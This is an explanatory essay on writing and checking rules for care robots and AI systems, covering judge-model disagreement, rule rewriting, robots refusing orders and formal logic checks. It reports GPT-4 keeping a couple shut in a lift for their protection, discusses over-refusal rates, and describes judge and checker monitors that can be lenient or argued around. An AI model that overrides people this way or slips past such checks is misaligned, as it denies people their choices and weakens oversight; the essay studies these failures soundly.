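The model also had to interpret the part of the law about allowing harm through inaction. It took this to cover letting two adults walk out of a lift. Another reader might say that opening a door for people who know the risk is not the same as allowing them to come to harm. The couple seemed not to know about the virus, but none of the model's replies proposes telling them. (The prompt offered four actions, all of them about moving the lift or its doors.)

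When the couple said "Open the pod bay doors, HAL", GPT-4 identified the line as coming from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, suggested that they might be trying to lighten the mood or express frustration, and kept the doors shut. The printed transcript ends with the couple still inside, although He and colleagues write that the model later released them.

A defender of the model could say that it applied the First Law correctly, since the law forbids harm through inaction and the virus was supposedly deadly. Interpretive ambiguity is a problem because a rule can allow an interpretation, like this one, that would horrify most people in that lift.

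### Five judges and 56 rules

To find out how often models disagree about a rule, He and colleagues asked five openly available language models to judge whether a chatbot's replies in real conversations with people complied with the rule. They tested the 56 rules from Claude's constitution one at a time.

For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The judges disagreed most often, in 94% of conversations, about a rule requiring a reply to "clearly recognize" a right to equality and protection against discrimination. They disagreed in 86% about a rule requiring a reply to show a desire solely for humanity's benefit, but in only 24% about a rule to oppose torture and 21% about one on freedom of thought and religion.

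The rule's wording probably explains part of this. A chatbot's reply to a request for a soup recipe won't mention equality, so one judge may decide that it fails to clearly recognise the right to equality, while another may decide that the rule doesn't apply.

The percentages come from chat cases and models that are now old, so they do not predict how often a robot's planner would misinterpret its rules. But the problem with the equality rule could easily occur with a household robot. If a rule told the robot to "clearly support her independence", judges could disagree about whether it was complying while it vacuumed.

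### Measuring the disagreement

He and colleagues measure disagreement by entropy, a quantity from information theory. If $P(y)$ is the share of judges who give verdict $y$, the entropy is

$$D=-\sum_y P(y)\log_2 P(y)$$

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Suppose five judges have to decide whether locking the woman's door at night counts as "harm". If all five agree, $D$ is 0. If they split four to one,

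$$D=-(0.8\log_2 0.8+0.2\log_2 0.2)\approx 0.72$$

If they split three to two,

$$D=-(0.6\log_2 0.6+0.4\log_2 0.4)\approx 0.97$$

This is the highest value that five judges can reach with two possible verdicts. A single dissenter produces three quarters of it, so an average can be high even when four of the five judges usually agree. The equality rule averaged 0.81, which together with the 94% figure implies that the judges split three to two in roughly half of the conversations. In those conversations, a developer who chose one of the five models at random would have had almost even odds of getting either verdict.

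Entropy measures how much the judges disagree, not whether they are right. If all five wrongly decided that a locked door can never harm anyone, the entropy would still be 0.

### Methods of interpretation borrowed from law

Judges also disagree about what words mean, and lawyers have developed methods for settling such disputes. The Congressional Research Service (2018), which advises the US Congress, describes two main schools. Textualists concentrate on the words of a law, while purposivists prefer the interpretation that best advances the law's purpose. Both use "canons of construction", presumptions about how to read legal texts.

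He and his colleagues turned these ideas into 12 written instructions for their judge models. One was to keep to the ordinary meaning of the words, and another was to consider what a reasonable designer wanted to achieve. The other ten came from individual canons. Under "negative implication", for example, a judge treats a list as complete and anything missing from it as deliberately left out.

The method of interpretation can determine what the care robot does. Draft rule 4 requires the robot to stay with the woman and call for help if she seems "ill, hurt or lost". Suppose a noise in the street has frightened her. A robot that applies negative implication may carry on with the dishes, because "frightened" is not on the list. A robot that considers the rule's purpose would probably stay with her.

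He and colleagues tested the methods on 5,000 conversations, using the five rules that had caused the most disagreement.

| Rule (shortened) | Entropy with no method | Lowest entropy with a method | Method that achieved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 | Negative implication |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 | Give every word some effect |
| Prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 | Negative implication |
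| Minimise assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | Purpose, or making the parts compatible |
| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.42 | Making the parts compatible |

The best method for each rule reduced entropy by a quarter to a third, which is useful but leaves a lot of disagreement. These figures also overstate the benefit, because the best of 12 methods was picked after seeing the results. No method worked well for every rule. Negative implication helped most with equality but made no difference to the rule on caution, and considering a rule's purpose slightly increased disagreement about human control.

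If the developer doesn't prescribe a method of interpretation, the model follows a default one. In a study by He and colleagues, five models judged conversations for which the literal and purposive methods led to opposite verdicts. Without guidance on method, all five tended towards the broader, purposive interpretation, especially for the rule on "life, liberty, and personal security". This tendency would not settle what to do in the woman's house, because a broad view of security supports locking the door, while a broad view of liberty supports leaving it open.

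### Rewriting the rule

The other remedy is to reword the text until different methods of interpretation lead to the same verdict. He and colleagues had one language model propose new wordings and a second judge conversations by each wording, using all 12 methods. One version of the procedure kept the wording with the least disagreement. In another, the researchers trained the first model with rewards for agreement and for small edits. They then measured the results on 5,000 new conversations.

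| Original rule (shortened) | Rewritten rule (shortened) | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect everyone's privacy, family and property | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Discourage and oppose torture and degrading treatment | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
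| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

These reductions are much larger than those from prescribed methods, although the two experiments used different rules and different sets of interpreters. Three of the five rules became prohibitions, which are easier to judge because even an unrelated text, such as a soup recipe, complies with all of them.

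But the new wording can also weaken a rule, although most of the seven people who compared the versions thought the rewrites kept the original meaning. The difference between opposing torture and not condoning it may be small for a chatbot, but it could be serious for a robot. If a visiting carer slapped the woman, the original rule would require the robot to object, while the new one would allow it to do nothing.

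Some rewrites lost the original rule's meaning altogether. One attempt to clarify the rule about long-term risks produced a requirement to include "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". It is easy to agree on whether a reply contains a song, so a procedure that rewards only agreement gives no grounds for rejecting such a rule. People therefore have to review the new text.

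Near-perfect agreement within one model doesn't show that another model will interpret a rule the same way. The 12 interpreters in this experiment were one model following 12 different methods. On the equality rule, that model gave almost the same verdicts whichever method it used, with an entropy of no more than 0.03, but five different models disagreed on the same rule in 94% of conversations. If the robot's maker replaces the planner's model in a software update, the new model may interpret the family's tested rules differently, even though their wording hasn't changed.

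### One rule among many

A model may also judge the same rule differently when the rule is part of a longer list. Several of the same researchers tested this with newer models in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026). They gave six judge models 500 conversations and 57 rules, simplified from OpenAI's published rules for its models, and compared each model's verdict on a rule by itself with its verdict on the same rule within the full set.

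In one conversation, a user asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old, and the chatbot replied that it generally was and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5, a recent Anthropic model, judged that this reply broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it was shown only that rule, but found no violation of any rule when it was shown the full set. Depending on the model, showing the full set significantly changed judgments on between 65% and 79% of the rules, nearly always towards leniency. These included important rules, such as a ban on pursuing objectives that nobody had given the model.

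Liao and colleagues then asked how often a model's overall verdict on a set of rules contradicted its separate verdicts on the individual rules. This happened in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations when the set had two rules, and in 40% to 80% when it had all 57. When the models had to list a verdict for every rule in the same answer, their overall verdict almost always matched the list. The contradictions therefore arose because the models judged individual rules differently when given the whole set, not because they made mistakes in combining their verdicts.

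Part of the increase may come from false alarms in the separate checks. If a judge wrongly found a violation in 2% of single-rule checks, and these errors were independent, 57 checks would produce at least one false alarm in about two thirds of conversations. Nobody had established the correct verdicts, so some of the lenient judgements may have been better. Lawyers also interpret a provision in light of the text around it, but they do so openly, and other people can challenge their reasoning.

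Requiring the models to go through the rules one by one made three of the six more consistent and two less consistent. Training a judge for consistency worked better, and so did rewriting the rules to make their relationships explicit. The care robot could sensibly check the two rules that have no exceptions, on emergency exits and on hurting or humiliating the woman it cares for, in separate calls. A few false alarms about those rules would be acceptable if the alternative is a model that treats them as flexible because they appear on a long list.

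### From words to centimetres

A robot also has to turn its interpretation of a rule into limits on physical movement. In *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) studied this with a simulated robot arm that pushed a 9 cm cube across a grid of nine squares. One of their laws made the centre square off-limits. This could mean that the centre of the cube must stay out of the square, or that no part of the cube may enter it. The robot could also check the cube's position only at certain moments or along its whole path. Waldner and colleagues regard all of these as faithful translations of the law, but found that compliance differed drastically between them.

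In the main experiment, the planner discarded any push that it predicted would move the cube into the forbidden square. In 64.7% of runs, no part of the cube entered the square, almost six times as often as with a planner that ignored the rule. The planner tracked only the cube's centre, but the test counted any part of the cube, so a cube whose centre was outside the square could still extend up to 4.5 cm into it. Errors in perception and prediction also contributed to violations, and adding a safety margin to allow for them raised the share of runs without a violation to 88.7%.

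"Leave the front door unlocked" has a similar gap. The robot could unlock the door and then park against it, or leave it unlocked with a handle too stiff for an 82-year-old. Draft rule 1 avoids this by referring to whether she can get out, but the robot then has to know how strong she is and how she behaves when frightened.

### The banana and the egg

Sermanet and colleagues also let people test a constitution check live by connecting Gemini to video calls as a "Constitution Officer". The model used the participant's camera feed to check whether an instruction broke its generated rules. Participants gave instructions such as to use the tool on the left on whatever was on the board, so that the model had to rely on the picture. It correctly allowed someone to cut a banana with a knife. When a hand lay on the board instead, it found a violation with a score of 92%, cited a rule against harming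 living things and suggested removing the hand.

In other cases, the model forbade cutting a banana because a rule protected fragile items, and forbade cutting an egg on the grounds that an egg is a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues attribute the banana verdict to a lack of common sense, but they don't count the egg verdict as a failure, because people disagree about the ethics of using animals for food.

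The verdict on the banana is a clear error. The model was right that bananas bruise easily, but it missed the purpose of the rule, which is to prevent damage that nobody wants. Badea and Artus would call this a mistake of intention, as opposed to an instrumental mistake, which comes from a false belief about the world. Hardly anyone who saw the case would defend the verdict, so developers can treat it as a fault and correct it with a better model, a clearer rule or a few examples.

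The egg is harder to classify. Most eggs from a shop are unfertilised, so the claim that this one was alive is doubtful. Correcting that claim would remove the model's stated reason, but some people would still object to using eggs. More accurate models and clearer definitions won't settle that disagreement, because the people involved already understand the rule and the facts.

Entropy cannot distinguish a misunderstood rule from a question on which thoughtful people disagree. Five judges might split three to two in either case. A developer has to look at the judges' reasons, and preferably show the case to people with different views. If those people agree once they know the facts, the model has made an error. If they still disagree, someone with the authority to choose has to do it.

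Both kinds of case will arise in the woman's house. If the robot refused to help her wash because it considered nakedness humiliating, that would be like the banana case. The question of whether a hallway camera humiliates her, even though she agreed to it last spring, is closer to the egg case. Her view should count for most on that question, and the family can record it in the file of settled cases while she can still explain it.

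## When rules conflict or an order should be refused

A robot can interpret two rules correctly and still be unable to follow both. Suppose the robot has one rule to keep the woman out of danger and another to let her come and go as she likes. She has twice walked out into the street on winter nights, and at two in the morning she is standing at the front door in her nightdress. If she tries to leave, the robot may not be able to keep her safe without stopping her.

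Scheutz and Malle, in *Think and Do the Right Thing*, express this situation in deontic logic. With $O$ for "obligatory" and $\Diamond$ for "physically possible", a robot faces a moral dilemma when

$$O A,\qquad O B,\qquad \neg\Diamond(A\wedge B)$$

A robot faces a dilemma when it ought to do two things but cannot do both. An order is often enough to create one. For example, a robot may be required to avoid harm and obey orders, while caring for a woman who would be harmed whether her door is locked or left unlocked. If her son tells the robot to do either, it cannot obey him without harming her.

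### Ranking the rules

The simplest way to resolve a conflict between rules is to rank them strictly, so that a lower rule matters only when the higher one leaves a choice. The robot then ignores how much is at stake. If safety ranks above freedom, it locks a person in every night, even if the danger is one in a million, and if freedom ranks first, it lets that person walk out into a snowstorm.

Asimov's laws, as written, are strictly ranked. In Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*, the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson point to Asimov's story *The Bicentennial Man*, in which bullies order a robot to take itself apart. The robot has to obey because obedience outranks self-protection, and it cannot fight back without harming the bullies.

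A strict ranking has an important advantage in that nobody can overturn the top rule by piling up small reasons against it. That suits the two draft rules without exceptions, on emergency exits and on hurting or humiliating her. It suits safety and freedom much less well, because people constantly trade a little of one for a lot of the other. Ranking also doesn't help when a single rule applies equally to two people, as Winfield's dithering robot showed.

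### Weighting them

Weights let the robot take amounts into account. Suppose the family scores each option from −2 (very bad) to +2 (very good) for safety and for freedom. Freedom has a weight of 1 and safety has a weight of $w$, so an option's total is

$$T = w\times\text{safety}+\text{freedom}$$

| Option | Safety | Freedom | Total if $w=1.3$ | Total if $w=1.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock the door | +2 | −2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
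| Leave it unlocked | −1 | +2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The robot leaves the door unlocked at 1.3 and locks her in at 1.4. No family could say with confidence which number is right.

A third option helps more than a better estimate of the weight would. Suppose the robot leaves the door unlocked but sets an alarm that wakes a neighbour, and the family scores this +1 for safety and +1 for freedom. The alarm then has the highest total for any $w$ between 0.5 and 3, so people who weigh safety and freedom quite differently can still agree on it. The proportionality test is useful in practice largely because it also involves looking for a milder option. But the result depends on the scores too. If the alarm wakes only a son who lives an hour away, its safety score might fall to −1, and the choice would again be a close one between the other two options.

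### Exceptions and referral

Rule writers can also settle a conflict in advance by writing an exception. The rule "Let her come and go as she likes, but stand in the doorway while a car is passing" leaves the robot very little to decide when a car passes, but it doesn't cover other dangers, such as ice on the step.

The robot can ask a person when it meets a conflict nobody foresaw. Scheutz and Malle describe how this can fail. In their example, a robot is caring at home for a largely immobile person who wakes in terrible pain and asks for medication. The robot must get a remote supervisor's permission to give any. It knows the medicine would be harmless in this case, but it can't reach the supervisor because the wireless connection is down.

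One suggested solution applies the principle, associated with Kant, that nobody can be obliged to do the impossible. The robot cannot obtain permission, so its duty to obtain it lapses. It gives the medicine and justifies doing so to the supervisor afterwards.

That result is reasonable only because the medicine in the example is assumed to be harmless. A rule requiring permission matters most when the robot's own judgement may be wrong, and under this reasoning anyone could cancel the rule by unplugging the router. It would be safer to decide beforehand what the robot does when nobody answers. The supervisor might authorise a single dose up to a stated limit. The family could likewise specify what the robot does about the front door if the neighbour doesn't pick up.

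### The Andersons' learned principle

The Andersons wanted to settle conflicts without anyone having to invent weights. They started from the philosopher W. D. Ross's view that people have several "prima facie" duties, such as keeping promises and avoiding harm, and that each is binding unless a stronger one overrides it. Ross gave no procedure for deciding which duty is stronger, and told people to use their intuition. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, object that this would let people rationalise whatever they felt like doing.

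Their alternative was to collect cases on which ethicists agree and have a program work out a principle that fits the verdicts. The first version dealt only with whether a health worker should accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. In one training case, a man refused an antibiotic that would almost certainly have saved his life, because of long-standing religious beliefs, and the verdict was to accept his decision. Four training cases were enough to produce a principle that covered all 18 possible combinations of scores because the question was so narrow.

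Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, extended the method to other dilemmas. One of their examples asks when a car should take control from its driver. The relevant duties include preventing collisions, staying in lane and respecting the driver's freedom, and the program learns as follows:

1. A driver changes lanes to avoid an object. The verdict is to leave the driver in control. The better action beats the worse one by 2 points on freedom and ties on the other two duties, which the program records as (0, 0, 2). It also records the reverse comparison, (0, 0, −2), as a wrong answer.
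2. The program begins with a principle so general that it prefers every action to every other. It then raises the minimum for each duty until the principle rejects the wrong answer. Here one minimum is enough: the preferred action must not be more than 1 point worse for the driver's freedom.
3. A second driver weaves between lanes on a clear road, and the verdict is to take control. The comparison is (0, 2, −2), which the existing minimum would reject, so the program adds another clause.

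With $\Delta$ for the difference between the two actions, the principle after both cases is

$$(\Delta_{\text{lane}}\ge -1\ \text{and}\ \Delta_{\text{freedom}}\ge -1)\ \ \text{or}\ \ \Delta_{\text{lane}}\ge 1$$

Under the second clause, an action is better if it clearly does more to keep the car in its lane. The first clause is so loose that only further cases could make it useful.

The Andersons report an earlier formal proof that simple weights cannot capture how duties relate to each other. In a weighted sum, enough small gains can outweigh any loss, but a clause that sets a minimum can prevent this. A robot can also cite the clause behind a decision and the cases behind the clause. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the program reports a contradiction, and the ethicists have to find what they left out. For example, they might approve a locked door for one woman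 but not for another in equal danger because the first had asked for the lock while she was well. They would then add her earlier request to the scoring.

To test the learned principles, the Andersons gave five ethicists 28 questions from four domains. The ethicists agreed with the program on 123 of 140 answers, or 88%. But 60% of the questions were cases the program had learned from, and one ethicist had worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. The other four agreed on 95 of 112 answers, or 85%. They disagreed most about whether to keep trying to change a patient's mind, the domain closest to the care robot's problems.

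The Andersons also put a learned principle into Nao, a small humanoid robot that reminded patients to take medication. A doctor entered how much harm a missed dose could do, how much benefit could be lost, and how soon each could happen. The robot then calculated how its duties changed as the hours passed. It reminded the patient when the principle favoured doing so, and emailed the doctor only when the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit. *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) describes this robot as a prototype. Their fuller care robot, which chooses between fetching a nurse, carrying messages and charging its batteries, is only an imagined scenario.

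The Andersons limit their method to narrow domains because nobody has produced a general set of ethical principles that everyone accepts. Ethicists agree more often about particular cases in a familiar setting than about general principles, and the Andersons think people will agree more easily on how machines should treat people than on how people should treat each other. They say a machine should not decide on its own where ethicists disagree.

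This limit would probably exclude the locked door. It also affects the medication principle, which assumes the patient is a competent adult. A robot that assumed the same about the woman might accept her refusal of a pill on a morning when she had forgotten what the pill was for.

### Five questions before obeying

Refusing an order is a special case of rule conflict, in which the duty to obey competes with something else. Robots have long been able to refuse orders they cannot carry out. *Sorry, I Can't Do That* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2015) lists five conditions for accepting an order, so that a robot could also refuse orders it should not carry out.

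| Condition | Question about the order | An order to the care robot that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Does the robot know how? | "Mend the boiler" |
| Capacity | Is it physically able? | "Carry me upstairs" |
| Priority and timing | Can it do this now? | "Vacuum the hall", while it is calling an ambulance |
| Role | Does the speaker's role oblige it to obey? | "Tell me the door code", from a stranger |
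| Permissibility | Would obeying violate a norm? | "Film her in the bath" |

*Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'* (Briggs, Williams and colleagues, 2021) treats the first three as uncontroversial and gives examples of what goes wrong without the others. In one, a robot follows a stranger down the street because the stranger asked it to. In another, a builder tells a robot to fetch one more plank, and the robot rips one off the neighbour's fence.

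Briggs and Scheutz built a basic version of these checks into a Nao. For an order $\varphi$, the central rule is

$$\text{obliged}(\varphi)\ \wedge\ \neg\,\text{permitted}(\neg\varphi)\ \Rightarrow\ \text{goal}(\varphi)$$

The robot adopts an order as a goal if the speaker's role obliges it to obey and it has no permission to refuse. A superior's orders create this obligation, except for some goals that only an administrator may set. The robot has permission to refuse any action that could harm someone, including itself.

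In one demonstration, a person tells a robot near the edge of a surface to walk forward. Its sonar detects the drop, and it replies, "Sorry, I cannot do that as there is no support ahead." The person repeats the order, and the robot objects that it is unsafe. The person then promises to catch it. The robot treats the promise as an exception to its rule about edges and walks forward at the next command.

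Giving a reason for a refusal lets the other person supply a missing fact. Briggs and colleagues think this would have saved everyone trouble in "Runaround". If Speedy had reported the danger near the pool, the engineers could have explained that they would die without the selenium.

But the demonstration also shows how easily someone could talk the robot out of a refusal. Briggs and Scheutz describe no check on whether the person can catch the robot, or intends to. The woman's son could promise to watch the door camera all night, then fall asleep. An exception that removes one of her protections should depend on something the robot can verify, or on a person outside the family.

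The word "possibly" causes the opposite problem. Either locking or unlocking the door could possibly harm her, so a robot that applied the rule literally would refuse both orders. Briggs and Scheutz present their system as a proof of concept, with explanations partly written by hand. In Scientific American's *Why Robots Need to Be Able to Say "No"*, Scheutz gives harder household cases, such as an order to run the waste disposal unit with spoons inside, or to lift a knife and walk forward when the robot is behind a cook. He says the programs are still a long way from handling them.

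### How people respond to a robot's protest

Briggs and colleagues summarise experiments in which participants told a Nao robot to knock down up to three towers of coloured drinks cans. The robot was finishing the red tower as each participant arrived. It knocked over the other towers when told to, but protested when told to knock over the red one. If the participant insisted, it protested again and eventually acted distressed. It obeyed after three repeated requests.

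When the robot protested, nearly all participants who still had other towers standing sent it to one of those instead. Those who returned to the red tower usually repeated the order, but roughly a third to a half of participants ended the task before the robot ran out of protests. The effect also appeared when the robot protested in text, and when a different robot had built the tower. In *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks* (2014), Briggs, Gessell and colleagues found that a humanoid appearance made no significant difference.

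A hidden operator controlled the robot, so these experiments tested people's reactions rather than a robot's judgement. The stakes were also low, since participants lost nothing by sparing a tower of cans. A son who believes that his mother could die in the street would probably insist. At least half of the participants did not stop early even for the cans, so a robot that should refuse an order has to keep refusing and not just protest.

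Wording also matters. In another experiment, 58 people in the United States watched videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot, teaching two people the board game Battleship. When one player leaves the room, the other asks Pepper either for a hint or to check whether there is money in the absent player's wallet. Pepper either gently asks whether the player should be requesting this or rebukes the player, saying it is wrong. Viewers found the rebuke far too harsh for the hint, and it made Pepper less likeable. There was weaker evidence that they found the question too mild for the wallet. Briggs and colleagues suggest that a robot that is unsure should err on the gentle side, at least if it is meant to be likeable.

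A gentle response can also be risky. Earlier work by two of the same researchers suggests that a robot can be a bad influence on the speaker and bystanders if it asks to clarify an improper order without refusing it. If the son orders a video of his mother undressing and the robot asks which camera to use, the robot implies that the order is acceptable.

A display of distress is harder to justify in the woman's house. If the robot acted upset whenever she reached for the door, it might keep her inside as effectively as a lock. That would exploit the kind of emotional illusion Boden and colleagues warn against. The robot can instead tell her that it is dark and icy and offer to call someone.

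### Obeying too much and refusing too much

A robot can wrong a woman by locking her in or filming her because her son told it to. It can also wrong her, less obviously, by refusing her a second glass of sherry or a walk in the rain. GPT-4 made the second kind of error when it kept a couple in a lift for their own protection.

Medical ethics once gave doctors much more power to override patients for their own good, but now gives more weight to the patient's choice. Anderson and colleagues use three criteria for a fully autonomous decision. The patient must understand the situation and the likely consequences, be free enough of outside pressure, and be free enough of internal constraints such as pain or irrational fear. Someone who meets all three may refuse even life-saving treatment. The woman may meet them when deciding about sherry but not about a night walk, or on Monday but not on Tuesday.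 A choice that looks unwise to the robot isn't evidence that she fails them.

Refusals are also wrong more often than a good test score suggests, because harmful orders are rare. Suppose one order in a thousand would cause serious harm, and a check catches 95% of harmful orders but wrongly refuses 2% of harmless ones. For every thousand orders, the robot would make about one correct refusal and 20 wrong ones. People in the household would soon learn to ignore its objections or find a way round them, including the correct ones.

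A robot that refuses to pour someone a glass of sherry leaves her free to pour it herself, but one that hides the bottle stops her. The robot should need much stronger grounds to interfere in this way than to refuse. The difference shrinks if she can't reach the shelf, because then the robot's refusal decides whether she gets the drink. The more a robot does for her, therefore, the stronger its grounds for refusing should be.

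### A check outside the planner

The planner is a poor judge of its own proposals because its goal is to finish the task, and its input may include a long message from the son about why tonight is different. A separate module can check the proposal using only the proposed action, the scene and the rule.

Scheutz and Malle began adding a check to the part of their robot software that carries out actions. Each plan comes with a list of forbidden actions, and the software compares every step with it. If a step matches, the software looks for another way to reach the goal. If there is none, it can use a moral reasoning program to work out whether refusing would be worse than acting, and otherwise the plan fails. Scheutz and Malle also wanted to forbid outcomes, which is much harder. Turning a key can go on the list, but to obey "do not leave her trapped", the robot has to determine whether a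 chair against the door would trap her. They had no settled way to limit how long that reasoning runs.

A second check adds little if it tends to make the same mistakes as the planner. If a planner and a checker each miss one harmful action in ten, and their errors are independent, only one in a hundred gets past both. But if both use the same model and camera image, they may miss nearly the same actions, and close to one in ten would still get through.

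Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares its semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. The models in its Gemini Robotics 1.5 system can detect people who enter the robot's work area and are designed to stop work. Google DeepMind says this is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system", so it cannot replace a conventional safety stop.

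Some safeguards need no model, so nobody can get around them by argument. A front door with an inside handle that always opens it, and that she can turn easily, would satisfy the rule about emergency exits however the planner interpreted it. A shutter that she can slide over the camera would work even if her son had rewritten the constitution. Such devices are crude, however, since a closed shutter would also keep the camera from seeing her fall.

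Of the robots discussed so far, the AutoRT office robots came closest to combining these layers, with a filter, conventional controls and human supervisors. Arkin's governor checked a robot's actions in simulation, and Briggs and Scheutz showed, using a Nao, that a robot can refuse an order from someone without the right role.

A human override should let anyone in the house stop the robot, but let very few people make it do something it has refused. Briggs and Scheutz's administrator role offers a model, provided the son does not hold it alone. Nobody should be able to override the rule against hurting or humiliating the woman the robot helps. A robot that goes limp while helping her out of a chair will drop her, so when told to stop, it should hold her steady until she is safely seated, and then stop.

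## Checking the rules by logic before the robot runs

People usually read a list of rules one at a time, and each rule can seem sensible, but whether two rules conflict often depends on which events happen, in what order and how far apart. Even ten short rules allow far more sequences of events than a family could discuss. In a formal check, a computer searches those sequences, including ones nobody would think to try. The check can show that the rules contradict each other or permit something their drafters meant to prevent, though it cannot show that the rules are good.

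### Obligation and permission

Deontic logic builds on the symbol $O$, for "obligatory", from the formula for a moral dilemma. $O\neg A$ means that A is forbidden, and A is permitted when it is not forbidden:

$$P A=\neg O\neg A$$

Bringsjord and colleagues propose a method in which people first choose an ethical code. The code may mix theories, for example by weighing consequences for doses of painkillers but using strict duties for mercy killing. People then translate the code into logic and add facts unrelated to ethics, such as the order of events in time and the floor plan of the hospital. The robot must prove that each of its actions is permissible. It must also carry out every relevant obligatory action, except where obligations tie or conflict. Without this second requirement, a robot that never moved would count as perfectly ethical.

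When the logic cannot settle a question, a human takes over with software for examining the robot's reasoning, so Bringsjord and colleagues chose a style of proof that people can follow. They cite the philosopher Leibniz's hope that two people in a dispute would one day sit down like accountants and say, "Let us calculate."

### Adding time

The care robot's rules also need deadlines and words such as "until", which temporal logic supplies.

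| Symbol | In words |
|---|---|
| $\square\,p$ | $p$ is true now and always |
| $\Diamond\,p$ | $p$ is true now or at some later point |
| $\bigcirc\,p$ | $p$ is true at the next moment |
| $p\ U\ q$ | $q$ happens at some point, and $p$ is true until then |
| $p\ W\ q$ | $p$ is true until $q$ happens, but $q$ may never happen |
| $\Diamond_{\le 1}\,p$ | $p$ is true within one minute |

(The earlier formula for a moral dilemma used $\Diamond$ for "physically possible". Here it means "at some point".)

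In the woman's house, the rule "keep the door locked until a carer replies" means different things under the two versions of "until". $U$ requires that a carer eventually replies, which no robot can guarantee, while $W$ allows the door to stay locked forever if nobody does. The English sentence doesn't show which one its author meant, so whoever writes the formula has to ask the author.

### Two rules about one door

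Suppose the woman has walked out into the cold at night, and someone with legal authority has approved limits on the front door. The family writes two rules:

- Rule A: when she asks for the door, unlock it within one minute.
- Rule B: at night, if she is alone, keep it locked until a carer replies.

With $\rightarrow$ for "if ... then" and $\wedge$ for "and", these become

$$A:\quad \square(\text{request}\rightarrow\Diamond_{\le 1}\,\text{unlocked})$$

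$$B:\quad \square\big((\text{request}\wedge\text{night}\wedge\text{alone})\rightarrow(\text{locked}\ W\ \text{reply})\big)$$

A checker would find this case because it looks for a trace, or timed list of events, that leaves the robot no way to obey both rules.

| Time | Event | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | She is alone and asks for the door | Unlock by 2:01 | Keep it locked |
| 2:01 | Nobody has replied | The deadline arrives | Keep it locked |
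| 2:05 | The carer replies | The deadline passed four minutes ago | The robot may unlock |

The robot has only two options: unlock the door by 2:01, which breaks Rule B, or wait for the carer, which breaks Rule A. But if the carer replies after 40 seconds, the robot can obey both rules, so a family that tested them with a neighbour waiting by the phone would not notice the conflict.

One repair exempts these night-time requests from Rule A and limits the wait. The wait ends when a carer replies, a smoke alarm sounds or ten minutes have passed since the request. If "release" stands for any of these, the rules become

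$$A':\quad \square\big((\text{request}\wedge\neg(\text{night}\wedge\text{alone}))\rightarrow\Diamond_{\le 1}\,\text{unlocked}\big)$$

$$B':\quad \square\big((\text{request}\wedge\text{night}\wedge\text{alone})\rightarrow(\text{locked}\ U\ (\text{release}\wedge\Diamond_{\le 1}\,\text{unlocked}))\big)$$

The stronger $U$ is safe here because ten minutes always pass. In the trace above, the robot now keeps the door locked until 2:05 and opens it by 2:06.

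But the new rules still conflict if the woman asks twice, as someone with early dementia may well do. Suppose the carer replies at 2:05 and the woman asks again 30 seconds later, before the robot has turned the key. Her second request starts another wait, which could last until 2:15, while her first still requires an open door by 2:06. The family can remove the conflict by counting a request only if the door is locked and no earlier request is waiting, so that the robot handles one request at a time.

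Another flaw is that any reply from the carer releases the door, even "No, keep her inside". A checker would report this only if someone had listed it as an outcome to prevent, because it isn't a contradiction. Logic also can't determine whether ten minutes is too long for a frightened woman to stand at a locked door.

### When, then, unless

Few carers or lawyers would want to write such formulas. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a restricted language for SLEEC rules, named after the initials of the five kinds of norm in the title. A rule has the form "when this happens, then do that within so many minutes, unless some condition holds, then do something else". Every event, condition and response must correspond to something the robot can detect or do.

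Their example is ALMI, a prototype home robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. Potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona helped to choose its tasks, which include helping someone cook pasta and calling for help after a fall. Two of its rules, slightly reworded, are:

- When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within two minutes.
- When a person is on the floor, call emergency support within four minutes, unless the person does not agree, then do not call within four minutes.

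Suppose a woman falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later. The two minutes for the emergency call then fall entirely within the four-minute ban. A checker can find this conflict, but people have to choose how to repair it. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute. This removes the conflict in the example, but the rule then protects her refusal for only one minute, even when there is no fire. The drafters could instead make the smoke alarm an exception to the ban.

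Another check revealed a worse problem. The rule about falls would forbid the robot to call for help when a person was unconscious and unable to agree, which is when they would need help most. Under the revised rule, a lack of agreement blocks the call only if the person is responsive. The robot therefore needs a new way to tell whether someone is responsive, such as asking "Are you okay?" and detecting whether anyone answers.

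Exceptions can have their own exceptions. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) discusses a healthcare robot that opens the curtains when told to, unless the user is undressed. It then leaves them closed and explains why, unless the user is "highly distressed", in which case it opens them. The last exception that applies decides, so the robot opens the curtains for a user who is both undressed and highly distressed. Earlier formalisations translated "unless" as "or", which the paper shows can lead to inconsistencies when a rule has several exceptions.

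### What the checkers found

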